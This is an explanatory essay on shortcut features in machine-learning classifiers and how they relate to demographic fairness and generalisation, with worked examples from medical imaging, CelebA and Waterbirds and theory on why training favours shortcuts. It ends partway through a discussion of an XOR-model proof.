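# Shortcut features and demographic bias in classifiers: why reducing reliance on them matters for generalisation and fairness

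## Background: classifiers, error rates by group and the argument in outline

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. It may assign a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "healthy", or a loan applicant to "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually build one by collecting past cases with known answers, called training data, and running an algorithm that adjusts the program until its output matches those answers as closely as possible. Any pattern that connects cases to answers can improve the match, whether or not the developers meant the classifier to use it. A shortcut is an unintended pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so in other data. A person's sex, race or age can serve as a shortcut.

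Shortcuts concern researchers in both robustness and fairness. Robustness researchers ask whether a model stays accurate on data unlike its training data, while fairness researchers ask who is affected by its mistakes. The two concerns arose separately, and Makar and D'Amour (2022) remark in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* that the connection between them is often unclear in practice. A popular argument links them closely, holding that reliance on shortcuts causes both kinds of failure and that reducing it should therefore help with both.

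### The cow on the beach

Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass is a good predictor of "cow" in most collections of photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the five most confident labels that Clarifai, a commercial image tagger, gave to each. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the case as a standard example of a shortcut.

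Beery and colleagues offered three photographs as examples and trained no cow classifier, although later papers often describe one that learned from cows on grass and then failed on cows on sand. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, are more careful and present their version, with cows in pastures and camels in deserts, as a thought experiment. Beery and colleagues ran their experiments on 57,868 images from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new ones, though the overall mix of species was similar. Background is probably not the whole explanation, since lighting also varies from camera to camera. When the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14%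 and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first.

Newer models share the weakness to varying degrees. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested models that take both images and text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised 88.0% of objects in everyday photographs when a typical companion object or setting was in view, and 67.6% when it was absent. The researchers picked the cue with the largest effect for each kind of object, so the gap is closer to a worst case than to an average. Context does not always help. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that masking the background lowered object recognition from 91% to 76% in one model, InternVL, but raised it from 62% to 71% in another, LLaVA. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that models often still confidently confirmed that an object was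 present after the experimenters had removed it from the picture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), a study of mismatched objects and backgrounds, found that recognition declines steadily as the two become less related in meaning.

### What training minimises

A classifier receives information about a case, called the input, X, and should output the correct answer, called the label and usually written Y. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output. In a table of loan applicants, income is a feature. In a photograph, a feature can be anything computable from the pixels, such as a patch of green or the outline of a horn. Core features, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, bear on the label in the way the designers intended.

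A protected attribute is a characteristic for which unequal treatment raises legal or moral concerns. United States law recognises race, sex, religion and disability, among others. Deleting the attribute from a classifier's input seldom removes the information about it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that many features with a slight connection to the attribute can together predict it accurately. Photographs of the retina, for example, predict a patient's sex very accurately. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss "fairness through unawareness" for the same reason.

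To train a classifier, developers first choose a loss, ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Average-error training then searches for the model f with the smallest mean loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gives every example the same weight, and its formula doesn't specify how the model should reach its answer. The label "cow" on a photograph doesn't show which pixels belong to the cow. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point about a classifier of water birds and land birds, which receives images and labels but no definition of either type. Wherever grass and cows appear together, a rule based on the grass can score as well as one based on the animal.

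### Counting errors by group

Suppose a classifier checks the X-rays of 1,000 patients for pneumonia. Makar and D'Amour use this setting, but the numbers here are invented.

| | Classifier's answer: pneumonia | Classifier's answer: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Patient is healthy | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, here 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier misses, 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags, 40 out of 800, or 5%. Accuracy alone can mislead when one label is rare. A classifier that labelled every patient "healthy" would be 80% accurate here but would miss all 200 ill patients.

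Now split the same patients by sex.

| | Classifier's answer: pneumonia | Classifier's answer: healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with pneumonia | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| Healthy men | 35 | 315 | 90% |
| Women with pneumonia | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Healthy women | 5 | 445 | 99% |

A demographic group, here men or women, is everyone who shares a value of the protected attribute. Each row of the table is a cell, which is one combination of attribute and label, such as women with pneumonia. The distinction matters because high accuracy for a whole group can hide errors in one of its cells. The classifier misses half of the women who have pneumonia but only a tenth of the men who do. Its accuracy is still higher for women, at 94% against 90%, because many women are healthy and it classifies almost all of them correctly. A fairness gap is a difference in false negative or false positive rate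 between two demographic groups, and here the gap in false negative rate is 40 percentage points.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the classifier does worst, in this case 50%. (Much of the technical literature calls cells "groups".) In a well-known example from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest cell, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. In the same paper, a training method aimed at the worst cell raised worst-group accuracy above 85%.

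Researchers have proposed dozens of formal criteria of fairness, and three matter most here. Independence, or demographic parity, requires that predictions do not depend on the protected attribute. The imaginary classifier fails this criterion because it flags 34% of men and 6% of women. Separation requires that predictions do not depend on the attribute once the true label is fixed. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which Hardt and colleagues named equalised odds. The classifier fails this criterion too. Calibration by group applies to the risk that most classifiers estimate before they give a yes or a no. In every demographic group, an estimated risk of 30%, for example, should come true 30% of the time.

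The table contains no risk estimates, but a rough equivalent is how often the classifier's answers are right. Of the patients it flags, 79% of the men and 83% of the women are ill. Of those it clears, about 5% of each sex are ill. Its answers are therefore almost equally reliable for men and women, but it misses five times as large a share of ill women as of ill men. *Classification* proves that when an illness is more common in one group than in another, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable answers across the groups. Hardt and colleagues point out that requiring independence can rule out a perfect classifier, which here would have to flag 30% of the men and 10% of the women.

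These figures don't explain why error rates differ between men and women. The classifier might be treating signs of a male body as evidence of pneumonia, which would make sex a shortcut. It might also have been trained on too few X-rays of ill women, or the disease might be harder to see in women's X-rays. All three criteria depend only on counts of labels, predictions and attributes, and different causes can produce the same counts.

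### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Developers usually test a classifier on cases set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Such a test cannot reveal a shortcut that works across the whole collection. For example, if nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, nearly every cow in the test set will too, and a classifier that relies on the grass can still score well.

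In the imaginary hospital, three quarters of the pneumonia patients are men. Suppose a second hospital also has 500 men, 500 women and 200 cases of pneumonia, but three quarters of its pneumonia patients are women. If the classifier is as accurate in each cell as before, this shift lowers its overall accuracy from 92% to 87%, because more of the patients now belong to the cell where it does badly.

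Worst-group accuracy limits losses of this kind, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the four cells and cannot fall below the lowest of them, whatever the cells' proportions. Sagawa and colleagues rely on this when they train for the worst cell to prepare a model for every possible mixture. But the limit holds only while the cases inside each cell stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the experimenters changed the mix of species within a rare cell. The worst-group accuracy of one method, which had looked slightly better than its rivals on the original data, fell by about 35%.

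### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Average-error training favours any cue that predicts the label, whether or not the designers meant the classifier to use it.
2. A classifier that relies on such a cue makes most of its errors where the cue points to the wrong label.
3. The cases where the cue misleads are often people of particular demographic groups.
4. The link between the cue and the label changes from one setting to another, for instance between hospitals, countries or years.
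5. A classifier that relies less on the cue should therefore be fairer and should also generalise better.

Few authors set out all five steps together, but each step has supporters. Arjovsky and colleagues state the first when they say that minimising training error makes a model absorb every correlation in the data. Sagawa and colleagues give unequal treatment and misleading correlations as two reasons to care about the same high error rates. These reasons roughly match the second and third steps. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) support the fourth in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where they say that such correlations are "spurious" because they tend to change with the data, though researchers disagree about what the word should mean. Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious about the third. They cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men and could infer an applicant's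 sex from the name of a women's college, but they link only some problems of unfair decisions to shortcuts.

Each of the five statements is disputed somewhere in the literature. The conclusion's claim about fairness depends on the third premise and its claim about generalisation on the fourth, so the argument supports both claims only for a cue that satisfies both premises. Using grass to recognise cows, for example, can hurt generalisation but harms no demographic group. A cue tied to sex or race that predicted the label equally well in every hospital might still produce unequal errors, but removing it would not make the classifier generalise any better.

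## What makes a correlation spurious, and when a demographic attribute counts

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence that disappears in a new sample, or the two things may share a common cause. Developers can't rely on this definition alone to decide which correlations a classifier should use, because some non-causal correlations are useful and some causal ones are misleading.

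Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon to illustrate the first problem. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time brightness are correlated even though neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

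Chest drains illustrate the opposite problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest, so the link between the illness and the drain is causal. But a classifier that looks for the drain mainly finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that it might miss people who arrive at an emergency department with a pneumothorax and no drain.

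Causes are also hard to establish from training data. A common test of causation is to change one thing and see whether another changes, but researchers can't do this with a collection of old X-rays. This may be why only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang examined define "spurious" in causal terms.

### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 that those papers often cited. From these 65 papers they drew up four "pragmatic frames", or practical reasons for objecting to a correlation. They applied the frames to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant. A paper could fall under several frames.

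| Frame | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in data the model has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

The counts are approximate because most papers do not define the term, and Bell and Wang had to infer the frame from each paper's stated reasons for the research.

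### The metal token

One of Bell and Wang's examples comes from Zech and colleagues, who collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

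A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was even lower within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined AUC of 0.931 was probably so high because the network could detect which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

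Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and NIH. They made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced this network's answers. Some highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, and which looks different in different hospitals. Because the heatmaps came from the hospital network, they don't show whether the pneumonia model used the token, although Bell and Wang describe the token as something that model had learned to detect, and Ye and colleagues write that pneumonia models rely on it.

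Another experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the pneumonia networks used some sign of the hospital. They varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each hospital. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The sign need not have been the token, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

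Suppose, though, that a pneumonia classifier does rely on the token. Its relevance depends on the task. The token helps to estimate how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, because the disease was more common at one hospital than at the other, but it has no bearing on whether an X-ray shows disease in the lungs.

Generalisability depends on where the developers intend to use the classifier. The correlation held for new patients at the two training hospitals but did not help in Indiana. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. If they meant every possible dataset, all correlations would be spurious, because none holds in all of them.

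One way to judge whether a correlation is spurious is to ask whether a human expert would rely on it. This test seems to rule out a piece of metal in an X-ray, since no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from one. The hospital or ward is a less clear case, because doctors do consider a patient's history and circumstances, and the location can be informative about both. Human practice may also be the wrong standard for a system that developers hope will outperform doctors.

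A classifier that treats the NIH token as a sign of health will harm ill patients at NIH by giving them scores that are too low. This can happen even while the correlation holds.

The frames conflict for some cues. Zech and colleagues note that a classifier that relies on signs of common medical practice, such as chest drains, may generalise well but have little clinical use. Bell and Wang give a similar example from content moderation. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so words for those groups are real and stable predictors of abuse, but a filter that relies on them will flag innocent posts containing words such as "gay". Conversely, researchers treat the link between blond hair and gender in celebrity photographs as spurious, though Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm.

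### Two formal definitions

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalises the relevance frame. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target. Some of the inputs, F_relevant, are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature outside F_relevant, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Spuriousness therefore depends on the data and the task, whether or not a model uses the correlation. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and a correlation with the bird's shape would be spurious.

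The survey also distinguishes correlations by origin. Water birds spend more time near water, so their link to water is "world-induced". If a photographer's signature appeared only on the pictures of water birds, its link to the label would be "sampling-induced". A more representative collection of photographs would remove the signature's correlation with the label but not the water's.

Ye and colleagues begin with the statistical meaning, but their formal definition has two other conditions. A spurious attribute must be "non-predictive" of the label, and it must occur with more than one label. The first condition is puzzling if taken literally, because a feature that did not predict the label in the training data would be useless as a shortcut. The second suits methods such as that of Sagawa and colleagues, which need examples of every combination of label and attribute, including land birds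 on water backgrounds.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to the definition by Ye and colleagues because a perfect correlation can also be spurious. If every water bird in a collection were on water and every land bird on land, a classifier could rely entirely on the background, but the definition would not apply. The survey's own definition covers this case, but it leaves developers to decide what is relevant.

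Combining criteria does not solve the problem of defining a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, describes them as correlations that are non-causal and unstable under distribution shift. Taken literally, this description excludes chest drains, which the paper lists as an example.

### Confounders, proxies and other sources of error

Machine learning researchers often call a misleading cue a "confounder", but in statistics a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated. In the pneumonia data, the hospital was roughly a confounder in the statistical sense, because it determined which token appeared in the X-ray and, through the patients it treated, how common pneumonia was. The token was a possible shortcut rather than a confounder.

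A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, as a patient's insurance can stand in for socioeconomic status (*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, 2020). A proxy is a shortcut only if a classifier uses it in an unintended way. Relying on a proxy can also matter legally, because it can amount to indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from direct discrimination, which is adverse treatment based on a protected attribute.

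Under-representation, such as too few ill women in the training data, can produce unequal error rates without any misleading cue, but adding women does not always equalise them. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that the share of women in the training data affected how well chest X-ray classifiers worked for each sex, strongly for some diseases. But some classifiers trained only on women still did worse on women than on men.

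Label errors can also cause unequal error rates, and they can create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports at Mount Sinai. The software labelled pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A feature that identified the hospital would therefore have predicted the label even if pneumonia had been equally common at all three. Testing the classifier on the same labels could not expose these errors, because wrong answers that matched the labels would count as right.

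### Three routes to a demographic gap

A gap in error rates between demographic groups can arise because the classifier uses the protected attribute itself as a shortcut, because it uses another shortcut that is unevenly distributed across the groups, or for reasons that don't involve a shortcut. All three may occur in a single classifier.

In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) trained networks that probably used sex itself as a cue. The networks learned to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, from images of the calf. Sex affects the risk of this disease, but the researchers deliberately exaggerated the link. When all the ill people in the training data were men, the AUC was 0.21 lower on a test set with equal numbers of ill men and women than on one with the same imbalance as the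 training data. Networks trained on balanced data performed consistently on both test sets. The study had only 147 participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women to chest drains, which were unevenly distributed between the sexes. Earlier research had found that classifiers detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues' classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with chest drains, whether or not the patient had the condition. In one dataset, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The classifier's AUC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set, but not on one balanced so that drains were equally common in men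 and women.

This does not prove that the gap disappeared entirely, and the patients also differed in their other illnesses. Still, Olesen and colleagues think drains explain most of the gap. If so, removing information about sex from the classifier would do little good, because it could still detect the drains. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) lists other features that could have similar effects, including body mass index, breast density and the brand of scanner. It recommends that auditors compare error rates across these features as well as across demographic groups.

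*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap in performance between age groups that may not involve a shortcut. A classifier of skin conditions was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Age looked like an obvious shortcut because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier strongly encoded age in its internal representation. The researchers trained versions that encoded age to different degrees. If age was a shortcut, versions that encoded it less should have been fairer. There was a weak tendency in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

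A small shortcut effect therefore remains possible, but something else probably caused most of the gap. Olesen and colleagues list several other possible causes for medical images in general: too few examples of a group, noisier images or labels, or a disease that is harder to recognise in some patients.

These differences affect the last step of the argument, that relying less on a cue should make a classifier fairer. Reducing reliance on a shortcut can narrow a gap between groups only if the shortcut helped cause it. Even then, developers need to know whether the cue is the demographic attribute itself or something else, such as a chest drain.

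### When the attribute partly causes the outcome

Sex is a cause of breast cancer in the sense that being female greatly raises the risk. The correlation is not statistically spurious. It holds in every hospital, and doctors use it. But Brown and colleagues cite men with breast cancer as an example of atypical patients who are likely to suffer when a classifier relies on a shortcut.

Some invented numbers show why even correct use of the link can disadvantage men. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the women who have a scan has breast cancer, and 1 in 10,000 of the men. Suppose also that a certain mark on the scan is 50 times as common in people with cancer as in people without it, for both sexes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer after seeing the mark are the odds beforehand multiplied by 50:

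- for a woman, 1/99 × 50 ≈ 0.51, or a risk of about 34%
- for a man, 1/9,999 × 50 ≈ 0.005, or a risk of about 0.5%

If doctors follow up every patient whose estimated risk is above 10%, they will follow up the woman but not the man, even though both scans show the same mark. Both estimates are correct, and the classifier is calibrated by group. But a man's scan must show much stronger evidence of cancer before doctors follow it up, so they will miss a larger share of the men who have cancer.

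Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that in such a case developers should match a classifier's reliance on sex to the true causal effect of sex, rather than remove it entirely. That would prevent a classifier from exaggerating the difference between men and women, as in the study by Knopp and colleagues, but it would not change the gap in my invented example.

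Race is a harder case because, as Yang and colleagues note, it may affect disease only indirectly, for instance through socioeconomic status, and its effect can vary between places and over time. They leave the decision of whether to use race as a proxy for such causes to those who deploy the model.

The gap is even wider for age and heart disease. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, simulated 500,000 people with the age distribution of England and Wales. A rule that flagged everyone aged 55 or over caught 86% of first heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths, and flagged 24% of the people who had none. A standard risk calculator that adds blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors caught the same share and flagged 21% of those who had none.

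A large fairness gap does not prove that a correlation is spurious. Age is clearly relevant to heart disease, and the link is stable. But a rule that predicts heart disease for everyone over 55 and no one under 55 misses every case in the younger group and flags every healthy person in the older group. The gaps between the groups in false negative and false positive rates are both 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

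In gender classification, the label is itself a protected attribute, and make-up is a possible cue. People use make-up to judge someone's gender, and social norms create a real link between make-up and gender. Its relevance depends on whether the task is to recognise how people present themselves or something else about them. The link also varies between cultures and periods, and a classifier that relied on make-up would tend to misclassify women without it and men who wear it.

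These cases make it difficult to say when a classifier uses an attribute improperly. A classifier may ignore information it encodes, so encoding an attribute is not in itself improper use. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) concludes that removing demographic information from a model's representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Brown and colleagues propose a practical test that counts an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance, though users have to decide how much improvement is considerable.

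Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, instead distinguishes two reasons a classifier might use signs of age to detect a disease. Older patients might be ill more often, which Sharma calls a shortcut, or the disease and ageing might change the body in the same way, which Sharma calls an overlap. For example, glaucoma and ageing both affect the optic disc at the back of the eye.

To tell a shortcut from an overlap, Sharma removed the main directions associated with age and sex from the internal features of six image models, retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained, and measured the loss in AUC. Sharma then repeated the test on pairs of ill and healthy patients of nearly the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex can hardly predict illness within such pairs, so the loss should disappear if it came from a shortcut and remain if it came from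 an overlap.

In one glaucoma dataset, the loss was as high as 0.09 among all patients but undetectable in 79 pairs matched by age. For enlarged hearts, matching by age alone left a small loss, which disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex. After matching, no loss in any dataset exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the original losses.

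This conclusion depends on a broad definition of a shortcut, which includes any use of the link between age and illness, even when the link is real. The glaucoma dataset did exaggerate the link, because its healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, but glaucoma also becomes more common with age in the general population. By the same standard, a breast cancer classifier that correctly estimated a lower risk for men would be using a shortcut, whereas Yang and colleagues would want it to keep that difference. The appropriate standard depends on whether the classifier is meant to find signs of disease in an image or to estimate a patient's risk.

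## Why training favours shortcuts, and who bears the errors

The first two steps of the argument are that training favours any predictive cue and that errors then occur where the cue is misleading. Both are roughly right, but each needs a correction.

### How a cue crowds out the core feature

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no loss, so it adds little to the gradient.

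With the usual loss for binary classification, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. As an invented example, suppose a simple cue agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 training photographs, while the core feature agrees in all 1,000. At the start of training, the network has not yet learned to distinguish the labels, so p is 0.5 for every photograph.

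- At the start, the 950 photographs push the cue's weight up with a total force of 475, and the 50 counter-examples push it down with a force of 25. The weight grows quickly.
- Once the network gives a probability of 95% to whichever label the cue suggests, the 950 push up with a force of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5. The 50 push down with a force of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, and the weight stops growing.
- All 1,000 photographs push the core feature's weight in the same direction. Their combined force was 500 at the start, but it is now 95.

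If the core feature takes longer to learn than the cue, the classifier has to learn most of it after this fall of about four fifths.

The 50 counter-examples provide half of the remaining training signal. The network could still learn the core feature from them, but a large network can instead memorise them, using details that happen to identify individual photographs. If it does, it will classify them correctly in training but get similar photographs wrong later. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives this account of shortcuts, drawing on several earlier papers.

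Counter-examples tend to stand out during training. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined scores used to find difficult training examples. One score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label, much like 1 − p. It identified counter-examples substantially better than chance in all five datasets tested. Another score counts how often a network learns an example and later gets it wrong. It worked well on the Waterbirds photographs but was only slightly better than chance on some more realistic datasets.

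### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA is the collection of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used in their test on blond hair. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training photographs in each cell:

| | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2% |

In these data, "not blond" is the right answer for 98% of the men, so a network can remove most of its loss on men without using their hair. It needs some information about hair to classify women, because a quarter of them are blond. The network may therefore recognise blond hair and still misclassify blond men. The odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man, so a classifier that weighed hair against these odds would need about 15 times as much evidence to call a man blond as to call a woman blond.

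In the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues that gave 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the network's progress during training fits the memorisation account. After one pass through the training data, it correctly classified 14.2% of the training photographs in the worst group and 25.0% of new ones. After another 49 passes, it correctly classified 99.9% of the training photographs in that group, but its accuracy on new ones had risen by only 16 points.

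The network misclassified 59% of the 180 blond men in the test set, or about 106. Its average accuracy implies roughly 1,040 errors among all 19,962 test photographs, so blond men account for 0.9% of the photographs and about 10% of the errors. The error rate for everyone else combined was less than 5%.

The second step of the argument holds here for error rates, but it may not hold for the number of errors, since nine in ten involved other people. Some of those people were probably women without blond hair, for whom the cue can also mislead. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts these women as a "minority group" for that reason, although they are the largest group in the table.

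The same paper reports error rates on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. A classifier trained for average accuracy wrongly flagged 25.4% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 3.7% of those that mentioned Christians. It missed 25.4% of toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 42.6% of those that mentioned Christians. We would expect these differences if the classifier treated some identity words as signs of abuse, but error rates alone can't prove that it did.

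### Memorisation and the size of the network

Larger networks can memorise more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, giving extra weight to the rare cells. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs in its worst cell. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph misclassified more than 60% in theirs, although their average error was lower.

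The researchers argue that training tends to find solutions with small weights, and that every memorised example makes the weights larger. A network that uses the cue has to memorise only the counter-examples, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is too unclear to give the right answer. If the core feature were unclear in 100 of the 1,000 invented photographs, using the cue would mean memorising 50 examples instead of 100.

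Sagawa and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its features. They assumed that the cue agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and is much less noisy than the core feature. Under these assumptions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples from its worst cell.

The failure can also occur without memorisation. When the researchers trained networks on CelebA in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, worst-group error exceeded 50% at every network size, including sizes too small to memorise the training set. In the earlier study by Sagawa and colleagues, a strong penalty on large weights prevented the network from memorising, and its accuracy in the worst group was 40.4% on the training photographs and 37.8% on new ones. The network misclassified most blond men, which raised its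 average error only slightly because there were so few of them.

### When the core feature would have been enough

A classifier may use the background of a photograph even when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. This is harder to explain than using a cue when the core feature is unclear.

A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple patterns before complicated ones. Grass is roughly a patch of green, whereas a cow's shape varies with its posture and the camera angle. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that this can't be the full explanation. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature was simple and always sufficient, while the cue was sometimes wrong. The classifiers could still learn to rely on the cue, for two reasons.

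The first reason concerns the size of the weights. The researchers found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of examples, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only the core feature therefore needs weights large enough to separate the whole training set. If it instead uses the shortcut feature for the many examples that feature fits, it needs the core feature to separate only a few counter-examples, so its weights can be smaller overall.

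Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the counter-examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. Suppose the cue is +1 or −1, and the classifier is scaled so that the closest training examples have a score of 1 in favour of the correct label. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the final classifier then gives the cue a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to make the closest examples wrong.

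The second reason is that training stops too early. The model comes to rely on the cue in the first steps of gradient descent, when all examples influence the update equally. Later steps can remove this reliance, but they become weaker as the loss falls. In the cases analysed, the cue's influence relative to the core feature shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the relative influence left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

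LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that simplicity bias can lead a small neural network to favour a shortcut over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a small share of cases, λ. The other numbers are noise.

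The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a batch of examples at each step. The proof assumes a sufficiently wide network, small initial weights, small steps and large batches. It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so counter-examples eventually become extremely rare.

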